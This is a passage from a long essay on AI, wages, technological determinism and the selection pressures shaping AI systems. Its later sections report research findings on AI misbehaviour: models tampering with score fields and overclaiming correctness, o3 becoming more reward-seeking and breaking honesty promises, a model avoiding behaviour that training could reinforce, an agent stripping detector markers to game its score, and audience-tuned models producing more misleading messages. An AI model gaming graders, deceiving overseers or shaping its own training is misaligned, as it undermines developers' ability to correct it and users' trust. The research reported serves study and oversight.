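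| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks within a few years, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Falls sharply, then steadies as wages grow with output |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat. But if machines also do the research that raises productivity, wages climb again after the collapse, although labour's share of income keeps shrinking. If a tenth of all income goes to the owners of something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual.

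In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead, to an economy in which computers can do all work. He assumes that any piece of work takes a finite amount of computing, that the supply of computing grows without limit, and that markets are competitive. Under these assumptions, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing needed to do the same work, because employers could use the computing instead.

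If a unit of computing produces $10 of output an hour, and doing one worker's job takes two units, that worker can earn at most $20 an hour. With 100 workers and 800 units of computing, the economy produces $10,000 an hour and workers receive $2,000, or 20 percent. When the supply of computing reaches 19,800 units, the economy produces $200,000 an hour. Workers still receive $2,000, which is now 1 percent, and labour's share continues towards zero as computing grows, even though wages don't fall.

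Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. The collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios doesn't contradict this, because the two papers use different starting points. In Restrepo's proof, the economy before AGI has no computing. Korinek and Suh's workers also end up no worse off than they would be with no automation, but they lose most of what earlier machines had added to their wages. People who moved to Restrepo's zone today would have to take their current tools with them to keep their current pay.

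They would also need land. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails for wages if other resources are scarce, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* builds on a similar point. Suppose output is proportional to L^0.6 × K^0.3, where L now includes AI workers and the exponents sum to 0.9 instead of 1 because the supply of land is fixed. If both the workforce and the stock of capital grow a thousandfold, the wage changes by a factor of 1,000^(−0.1), or about one half. Technology would have to become twice as productive to restore the wage. Epoch AI does not conclude that people would starve, because they could have other income.

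None of these models shows that automation is lowering wages now. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. Suppose, for example, that there are ten units of capital per worker and labour's share of income is s, so the wage is s × 10^(1−s). The wage is 1.44 when labour gets 66 percent of income, 1.58 at 50 percent, 1.26 at 20 percent and 0.79 at 10 percent. As automation lowers labour's share, wages therefore rise at first and then fall.

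Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialized countries are all still at the stage where wages rise as labour's share of income falls. They attribute 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to that falling share. This is encouraging for the next stage of automation, but it doesn't rule out the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh describe, which also follows a period of rising wages.

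### What could keep wages up

Some human work might remain a bottleneck, so that the economy could not keep growing without more of it. If machines can never do such work, wages can rise indefinitely, as they do under business as usual. But in Restrepo's model, the firms that depend on bottlenecks eventually automate all of them. As everything else becomes abundant, the price of the scarce human task rises until even a very expensive machine is worth using. Weeding between the rows was this kind of bottleneck for horses, and it gave International Harvester a good reason to design the Farmall.

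Checking the work of machines is a more promising candidate. If AI systems produce far more than people can check, people who can judge the results and take responsibility for them should be in great demand. But employers may not keep paying people to do it. At the software company that doubled its code changes with the help of AI, people reviewed a smaller share of them than before.

Other work may stay human because customers want a person to do it. Restrepo calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality and live performance as examples. He thinks people may keep doing much of this work, but the cost of replacing them still limits what they earn. In his example, some patients prefer a human therapist, but they might change their minds if a machine had complete information about them, worked without tiring and was as good as the best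 therapists in the world.

The limit disappears if customers insist on a human whatever the alternative. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows how this could even raise labour's share. Suppose people's satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human-made goods is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

At first, consumers value machine-made goods much more than human-made goods, but they gradually tire of both. If there is always one unit of human-made goods, labour's share of spending rises from 9 percent with one unit of machine-made goods to 52 percent with five and 99 percent with ten.

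Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero. The example works only if people get tired of everything machines make, and machines may keep producing new kinds of things that people want. Even if labour kept its share, most of it might go to a few star entertainers.

Horses have had a small revival of this sort. A government survey counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States in 1999, more than farms alone had in 1958, and almost all were for recreation. Better tractors don't reduce the need for horses in racing and riding lessons. But the 1999 count is only about a fifth of the number that once worked on farms, and owners support most of these animals with money from other sources.

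Scarce computing power is probably the best protection in the short run. In the cooking example, a hundredfold rise in the cost of machine time raised the person's maximum wage a hundredfold. Korinek and Suh describe what happens when machines suddenly become able to do a group of tasks but the chips to run them don't yet exist. People keep doing the tasks at first, but their wages fall as the chips arrive, until machines have taken over all of these tasks. Wages then rise again, but only if some human work remains for investment to make more productive.

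Restrepo likewise finds that a shortage of computing makes the transition gradual, while a shortage of know-how makes it abrupt, with sudden losses for the people whose tasks machines learn to do. Chip rents rose during 2026, which suggests that computing is scarce now. But manufacturers can make more chips, so the protection this scarcity gives workers should weaken as supply catches up, unless energy or raw materials set a lasting limit.

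If none of these protections lasts, people's incomes will depend mostly on who owns the machines. In the example with 100 workers and 19,800 units of computing, the computing earns $198,000 an hour. Divided equally, that would give each worker $1,980 an hour on top of the $20 wage, while workers who owned no computing would have only the $20. Restrepo suggests either paying a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it.

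## Does competition leave any choice about what is automated?

Besides sharing out the income from machines, a society might try to stop them from taking over some kinds of work. That is possible only if a firm or a country can turn down a profitable technology without losing out to others that accept it. People who doubt this hold a version of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops largely by its own logic and society has to adapt. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam mill gives you the industrial capitalist.

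Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, make perhaps the strongest recent case that people cannot choose what AI automates. They argue that somebody will inevitably build AI systems that replace workers entirely, and that everyone else can only hasten or delay this. All three work at Mechanize, which sells AI developers simulated work tasks for training their systems and aims to automate the whole economy. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago, who answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*, also has a commercial stake, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI to work on behalf of individual users.

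### Simultaneous inventions and missing wheels

Barnett and his co-authors begin with inventions that several people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in England ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On this view, an invention follows soon after its prerequisites. The essay estimates that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

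This is good evidence that progress rarely depends on one inventor. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But Hall and Héroult were both trying to make aluminium, so their simultaneous discovery doesn't show what happens when people decide they don't want a technology.

The essay also cites isolated societies that developed the same technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet both societies had irrigation, street grids, currency and standing armies. Drago's best counter-example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the things that distant civilizations invented independently. People in Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but built no carts, although the Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long.

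The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull a cart. Drago objects that they could have made wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. If the lack of draught animals explains even part of the difference, the example only slightly weakens the claim that similar problems lead to similar solutions, because that claim holds only where people have similar resources. The example is harder to reconcile with the essay's bolder claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. *No True Scotland* collects other cases in which premodern societies diverged, and suggests that there are more workable paths, and broader ones, than people assume.

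However, these societies could diverge partly because they were isolated. The Maya could manage without carts as long as no rival had them. Today, when a firm or country gives up a technology, its rivals can almost always buy or copy it.

### Nuclear power, cloning and failed bans

Barnett and his co-authors give several examples of governments that tried to hold a technology back and failed. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs to Europe and America. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

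Regulation nearly ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this restraint was easy because coal, oil and gas do much the same job at a similar price. They think nuclear weapons are a better test of restraint because nothing else is as powerful. Many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

The record on nuclear weapons is more mixed than this suggests. Eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have them, although many others could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Some countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's, which is a partial substitute. Even so, restraint did much to limit the spread of these weapons, though it did not prevent their invention. How widely a machine is used matters to workers at least as much as whether it exists.

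The essay treats human cloning as a real but weak counterexample, because a clone takes decades to grow up and cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation. This seems right, since a country that cloned its best engineers would wait about 25 years for the clones to start work. A ban that gives up so little in the short run is much easier to keep than a ban on a machine that would raise profits next year.

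With these exceptions, the claim is that people fail to restrain a technology when it offers a large and quick advantage that nothing else provides. Drago, who does not discuss cloning, calls this unfalsifiable. If people give up a technology, a determinist can always say afterwards that its advantage was not decisive. The complaint is fair unless somebody estimates the advantage beforehand. Barnett and his co-authors have in effect done so for AI, by predicting that any nation that refuses it will quickly fall far behind. If a major economy gave up a highly profitable use of AI for decades and kept pace with its rivals, that would count against their prediction.

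Drago's stronger point is that people can create substitutes. Governments subsidized solar power for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they made more of them, and solar power can now compete on price. Whether a technology has a good substitute at any given time therefore depends partly on what people have invested in.

### Can AI that assists people compete with AI that replaces them?

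Drago wants developers to invest in AI that helps people do their work instead of doing it for them. Barnett and his co-authors expect such AI to lose in the long run, and illustrate this with cleaning. A vacuum cleaner helps a person work faster, but every room still needs a person to clean it. With robots that work alone, a company could clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners.

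Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and cleans two rooms an hour, so the labour costs $10 a room. If better tools allowed the cleaner to do ten rooms an hour, the labour would cost $2 a room. A robot that cleaned a room for $1.50 would still be cheaper, but one that cost $3 a room after repairs and supervision would not. If the cleaner's pay then fell to $10 an hour, the labour would cost $1 a room, and even the $1.50 robot would be more expensive. Competition therefore leads to full automation only if machines become cheaper than a person with good tools. That may well happen in most jobs, but the fact that robots can work in larger numbers does not show that it will.

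Drago thinks tools that assist people have an advantage in the meantime. They have more potential customers than systems that replace whole jobs, and individuals try new products faster than companies do, so their developers can learn and improve more quickly. People who fear for their jobs will also pay for tools that keep them employable. But he recognizes that this market depends on people having money to spend. If many people lose their incomes before the tools are good enough, developers will have little reason to continue building them.

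He also argues that a company that believed in its own inevitability would not need to recruit. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Barnett and his co-authors accept that people can change the timing, which still gives a company a reason to recruit. But accepting this concedes a lot, since a ten-year delay would let a 55-year-old cleaner keep working until retirement.

### Why competition might override a society's choice

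Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. In a 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he agreed with the common view that technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Any group can ignore a new technology at first. But if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group. The fear of losing a war may be enough to make them adopt it.

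Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century. By his account, the government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but it fell far behind Europe and America in weapons. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years, a revolution brought in a government determined to learn everything it could about Western industry.

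Dafoe thinks competition leaves some room for choice. It spreads a technology only if the technology gives its users a practical advantage, at least one group adopts it, and that group can put pressure on the rest. Japan was an island and hard to invade, so the last condition was not met there for two centuries. Dafoe notes that scholars who study particular inventors and decisions usually find that choices matter, while those who study centuries usually find patterns that nobody chose. He thinks both can be right at the scale they study. Even if competition makes an outcome nearly certain over several centuries, a government may still be able to refuse it for longer than its citizens will live.

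This kind of pressure has also weakened, because military competition has declined a great deal. Dafoe adds that a claim about falling behind a rival can still persuade a government to change course. He is doubtful about steering technology towards a better path, because someone would have to identify two workable paths that others are not already pursuing, then predict the long-run effects of each. He nevertheless supports extra work on AI safety, which he compares to inventing the seat belt before the car.

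### Rivalry between states since 1820

If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad tested this in *Technological Change and the International System*, using records of twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008.

In their model, a government weighs support from firms that a new technology would hurt against support from consumers it would help. The government also wants to avoid losing a dispute with another country. When other countries are close to it in strength, a small technological gain is enough to put it ahead of several of them, so it gives up more by blocking the technology.

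Milner and Solstad therefore measured how unevenly countries shared the world's population, military resources, steel production and energy use. Their index is 0 if all countries have equal shares and 1 if one country has everything. In a world of four countries with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the index would be 0.6. The actual index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

In an average year, the number of units of a technology per person grew by 4.26 percent. When power was one standard deviation more evenly spread (about 0.04 on the index), estimated growth was 5.6 percent. Over twenty years, the number of units per person would grow about threefold at the higher rate, compared with about 2.3-fold at the average rate. The relationship became about 20 percent stronger when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign rival. Changes in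 the balance of power helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

Sweden illustrates how this might work. Its parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years when the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments, which supporters compared to building fortifications. By the early 1870s the government was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on railways.

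There is less statistical evidence than the 82,567 observations in the main analysis suggest. The index has the same value for every country in a given year, so it has fewer than 200 values, which change slowly. Many other things also changed over those two centuries. Allowing for the spread of democracy reduces the estimated effect by more than a third in the yearly figures for the whole world. If the estimate is about right, concentration one standard deviation above average would slow the growth of a new technology to about 2.9 percent a year. Governments in a less competitive world evidently have more room to resist new technology, but most of them still adopt it.

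### When American farms lost their Mexican workers

Competition pushes firms towards the cheapest option, and governments can change which option is cheapest. Between 1942 and 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico allowed American employers to hire Mexican workers known as braceros, mostly for seasonal farm work. The US government ended the programme to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) examines what happened when almost half a million braceros could no longer come.

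They first calculated what theory would predict for a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the workforce. If farmers could change nothing else, wages would rise by about 12 percent. If farmers could buy more of the equipment they already used, the rise would be about 3 percent. If they could also switch to less labour-intensive methods or crops, wages might not rise at all.

To see why, suppose a ton of tomatoes costs $10 to pick either by hand or by machine, so farmers use both methods. When many pickers leave, farmers compete for those who remain. But any raise would push the cost of hand-picking above $10, making it cheaper to buy another machine. So wages stay where they were, and machines pick more of the crop.

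The data fit this last prediction. Wages and employment followed similar paths in states that lost about a third of their hired seasonal labour and in states that had no braceros. Clemens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the policy on either, and they could reject the rise in wages that theory predicts when technology stays the same. Farmers adopted labour-saving methods and changed what they grew.

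Inventors responded too. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, counted American patents for harvesting and mowing technology related to sixteen crops. The share of seasonal labour supplied by foreign workers had ranged from 2 percent for tobacco to 55 percent for lettuce. After the programme ended, patents rose by 3.3 percent for each additional percentage point of foreign labour. At that rate, patenting for a crop with 30 percent foreign labour would rise by about 90 percent relative to a crop with 10 percent. The effect appeared quickly and lasted at least fifteen years. Sixteen crops is a small sample, but the result held when San used distance from Mexico to predict which crops would depend on Mexican workers.

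Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that prices and the supply of labour or materials affect what people invent. A shortage of workers could push invention either way, because it makes machines that replace workers more valuable but leaves fewer users for tools that help them. San found the largest increases in patents for the most labour-intensive tasks, which suggests that the incentive to replace workers was stronger. He also cites research showing that higher energy prices led inventors to work on saving energy.

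In states that had taken part in the bracero programme, farms lost more value in the counties that had relied on it most, which suggests that farmers would rather have kept the braceros than mechanize when they did. The American government therefore influenced which farm tasks machines took over, although it was trying to do something else. A policy that made workers cheaper to employ, or machines more expensive, should discourage automation. San suggests that automation may also slow itself down, because workers who lose their jobs to machines become cheaper to hire. But this works by lowering pay, so people may keep their jobs and still have lower living standards.

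### How people could lose influence without anyone intending it

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that competition could reduce people's control over society even if no AI system rebels and nobody wants that result. They note that institutions serve people partly because institutions depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can influence institutions by withholding their work or money, as well as by voting.

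As AI systems become cheaper and better than people, each institution has more reason to rely on them. A company that refuses may lose business to its rivals, and a government may fall behind other governments. Each substitution may look sensible but leaves the institution slightly less dependent on people. The effects can reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers, and those companies can spend profits lobbying against rules that would protect people's influence.

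Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that this would happen if developers could make AI systems do what their users intend at little extra cost. People could then ask their own systems to warn them and act for them. He was more worried that a small group would use AI to seize power. His objection is stronger against a loss of influence that nobody notices than against one that everybody can see coming but that no company or country can avoid by holding back alone without falling behind.

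Mechanize gives a different reason for optimism in another essay, which Drago quotes. It argues that the rich don't have complete control, because governments already redistribute income on a huge scale although many rich people would prefer them not to. Drago replies that governments have so far needed productive citizens. He argues that in many countries that live on oil revenue, rulers profit while most people gain little, because the state doesn't depend on their work. Mechanize cites Qatar as a country that has shared such wealth widely, but Drago thinks it is an exception.

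Barnett himself has put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence at one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. In the same article, he warned that people might also lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether votes and property would protect people if they lost their bargaining power as workers. Votes and property are most useful if people use them to make rules while employers and governments still need human workers.

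### Attempts to slow AI down

Some people who build AI are asking for rules of this kind. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him.

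In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies, and it would allow the government to block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

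A simple example shows why a company might ask for a rule that it could follow voluntarily. Suppose two developers each gain 5 if both wait and 3 if neither does. If only one waits, it gains nothing and its rival gains 8. Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both waited. A law that makes them both wait raises each developer's gain from 3 to 5. If AI companies are in this position, competition limits what each can do alone, but they could still agree to wait together, or a government could require them to.

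Companies that want to protect their position could make the same requests. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms would shape the rules to suit themselves. Safety advocates, on the other hand, objected that a bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker than the main bill already there. This was partly because the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. We cannot tell from a company's support for regulation alone whether it wants to escape a race or keep out competitors. Its acceptance of rules that burdened it more than its rivals would be better evidence of its motive.

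Foreign competition is a harder problem. Chinese developers are some months behind the leading American ones. If the gap were six months, two 90-day waits that applied only to American companies would close it, assuming Chinese progress continued as before. American restrictions on advanced chips might prevent that by slowing Chinese developers. An agreement with China would spare both countries the choice between waiting and keeping up, and may be easier to reach while few countries can build the most advanced systems. Milner and Solstad point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology even during the Cold War.

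But even a successful agreement of this kind would have little effect on which jobs machines take over. Amodei's waiting period would apply to using powerful models to build their successors. Meanwhile, a company could keep replacing its call-centre staff with the models it already had.

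## What is selecting AI systems today?

Waiting periods and chip controls affect how soon one AI model replaces another much more than they affect which traits the next model has. Those traits depend on selection at several levels. During training, selection acts on the model's behaviour as the developer adjusts its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. Later, the developer chooses among finished versions, and customers choose among products. Models that work as agents, carrying out tasks with little supervision, can also copy methods from one another.

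Selection is blind when no agent with foresight chooses which variants survive. The levels differ a good deal in how far anyone looks ahead:

| Level | What varies | What passes on | Who or what chooses | How blind the choice is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A model's attempts at a task | Weights, adjusted towards high-scoring attempts | Usually an automated grader | The grader has no foresight, but the people who wrote it had some |
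| Choice of versions | Candidate models and training methods | Weights, methods and text written by older models | The developer | Least blind, though limited by what the developer's tests reveal |
| Evolutionary code search | Programs that a model rewrites | The text of the program | An automated score | Blind at each step, but people set the score and can read the result |
| Market | Released models | Whatever developers keep from products that sell | Customers, and developers who withdraw products | Each buyer looks ahead a little, but nobody chooses the overall result |
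| Imitation among agents | Solutions to a task | Text that other agents read | The agents that copy | Nobody need choose which solution spreads |

### How training favours whatever earns reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest version discards the failed attempts and trains the model to imitate the rest.

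Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10 percent of its attempts at some programming problems. The grader passes 80 percent of the attempts that use the shortcut and 40 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 attempts, 80 pass with the shortcut and 360 pass without it, so a model that imitated the passing attempts exactly would use the shortcut 18 percent of the time. Each round of this imitation doubles the ratio of shortcut attempts to other attempts, so the shortcut's share reaches 64 percent after four rounds and 88 percent after six.

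This is the same S-curve that describes one technology replacing another. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning that also yields an equation close to the replicator equation. An AI system's attempts at a task have no offspring, but each one changes the weights that produce later attempts, much as the units in Papale and colleagues' simulation altered their environment.

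The main claim of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is that a pattern of thought gains influence in a model to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Different patterns can be selected in the same training. One model might try to write working code and another might work out what the grader checks. Both would pass a sound set of tests, but the second would score higher if some of the tests were faulty. A shortcut can't spread if the model never tries it, and the essay gives this as a likely reason why many models finish training without cheating in ways that their graders would have rewarded.

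A developer who watches only the scores may not notice that a model has learned a shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in four controlled environments learned shortcuts such as overclaiming that their answers were correct or tampering with a score field they could access. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or rose as the shortcut became more common.

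### Models that side with their grader

To find out which of the two a model is doing, a researcher has to test it where the grader's preferences conflict with those of the people the model is meant to serve. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The more closely a model's code matched the grader's described preference, the more reward-seeking the researchers judged the model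 to be.

They needed the second party because an earlier version of the method had failed. Models that read about only one party's preference tended to infer that everyone else shared it, so a model that shifted towards the grader's style might have been trying to please users. They tested the version with two conflicting parties on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified which party each model served.

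As training went on, o3 followed the grader more on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied among them. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and finishing its task. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time after reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 percent after reading that it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

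The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that honesty earned reward, which is a worrying reason for a model to be honest. However, these figures describe unfinished versions of o3, not the one that OpenAI sold. The effect may also depend on the training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. o3 probably had far more reinforcement learning, so both results can be right.

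Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a common framework for such results. Trait Selection Decomposition measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

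Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 attempts, split evenly among different kinds of task. With ten kinds, the model can practise a trick that works on only one of them in 1,000 attempts, and with a hundred kinds, in only 100. It can practise a habit that helps everywhere, such as working out what the grader checks, in all 10,000 attempts in both cases. More varied training therefore favours general habits over narrow tricks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion, provided that reward-seeking improves performance on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic and careful planning, so varied training need not be bad for the model's users.

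Developers can also reward the traits they want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in health, science and education, rewarding truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, to see whether these traits would carry over to other settings. A model that understands its training can complicate this. OpenAI describes an internal model that sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce, or asked for its output to be left out of training.

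### What developers choose and what they pass on

Developers usually test several versions before they release one. Some of these tests play no part in training, so they can catch a model that has only learned to get high scores from its grader. But a developer who keeps changing the training until a model passes may select models for doing well on the tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that a model wanting to be released would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

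An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, shows how a developer can choose the wrong version to release. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version that flattered users and endorsed poor ideas, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small trials suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results.

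A new model may inherit far more from the way its predecessor was trained than from its predecessor's weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats training recipes as the population under selection. In the paper's model, recipes that score well leave more descendants, and any heritable trait correlated with a good score can spread. One such trait is how strongly a recipe applies a later stage of training, which can improve an AI model's performance on a proxy while making it worse at its intended task.

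Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, which can pass on more than the developers intend. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a "student" model picked up a "teacher" model's preference from the teacher's answers, even though other models had filtered those answers to prevent this. It happened even when the filtering models had been told what to look for.

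### Programs that evolve by design

Some developers now use evolutionary search to write programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company announced in May 2025, works like this:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that gives any version a score.
2. The system picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other good programs as inspiration.
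3. A language model reads them and proposes changes to the parent.
4. The system runs the new program and scores it.
5. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again from the second step.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for about three-quarters and improved on it for about a fifth. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software for training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 percent.

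The language model's proposed changes are more likely to work than random ones, so this is directed variation. Selection still matters, because the results were worse when the developers removed the evolutionary part and kept asking the model to improve the original program.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar search to the program that does the rewriting. Each variant is a coding agent that combines a fixed language model with the software that controls how it reads files, edits code and checks its work. A parent examines a record of tasks it failed, then edits its own software to produce a child. The system tests the child and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Agents with higher scores and fewer children are more likely to become parents, but weak agents also have some chance, because a poor design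 may lead to a better one.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, up from 20 percent for the original. On a second benchmark, the score rose from 14 to 31 percent. Both searches depend heavily on the quality of the score. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues asked for agents that would stop pretending to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers' detector relied on.

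### Releases, market shares and the case of GPT-4o

Once a developer releases a model, customers do some of the selecting, and they often choose a newer model from the same company. In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed businesses that build on AI models. In the previous year, 66 percent had upgraded with their existing supplier and only 11 percent had switched to another. This resembles the larger economy, where firms replace their own products more often than rivals replace them.

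Customers and platforms can also select among instances, the running copies of a model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives the examples of a customer who assigns the next job to the instance that completed the last one and a platform that cuts off an instance for breaking a rule. If the instances share weights, this selection preserves whatever distinguishes the chosen ones, such as their instructions or stored memories.

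OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they preferred the old model's warmth and others because they had come to think of it as a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

The protest shows that users' attachment can keep a model in service, at least for six months. But the 0.1 percent figure is a poor measure of the model's popularity, because free users could not choose it and everyone else had to switch away from the newer default. OpenAI controlled which models people saw, and it could free scarce chips by withdrawing one.

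Retirement also differs from extinction because a developer can keep a model's weights and run it again. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for as long as the company exists, it would preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download.

### Tuning models to win an audience

A company can also feed its customers' preferences back into training, as OpenAI did with users' ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different personalities said what they thought of both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the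 model only on the message the majority picked. A second method, which usually worked slightly better, also trained the model to predict what the audience would think.

These results are for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version, minus 50 percentage points. A stronger model, GPT-4o, judged which messages were misleading.

| Task and model | Gain in contests won | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
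|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them against the facts, so an invented detail that made a pitch more appealing counted in its favour, although nobody had selected for deception.

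The increases are mostly small in absolute terms, and Llama's posts became more accurate as they became more popular. It is also unclear how well a simulated audience represents a real one. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent). This supports the gain in sales appeal, but real customers also return products and leave bad reviews, which would discourage some of the deception that the experiment rewarded.

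### Cheating that spreads between agents

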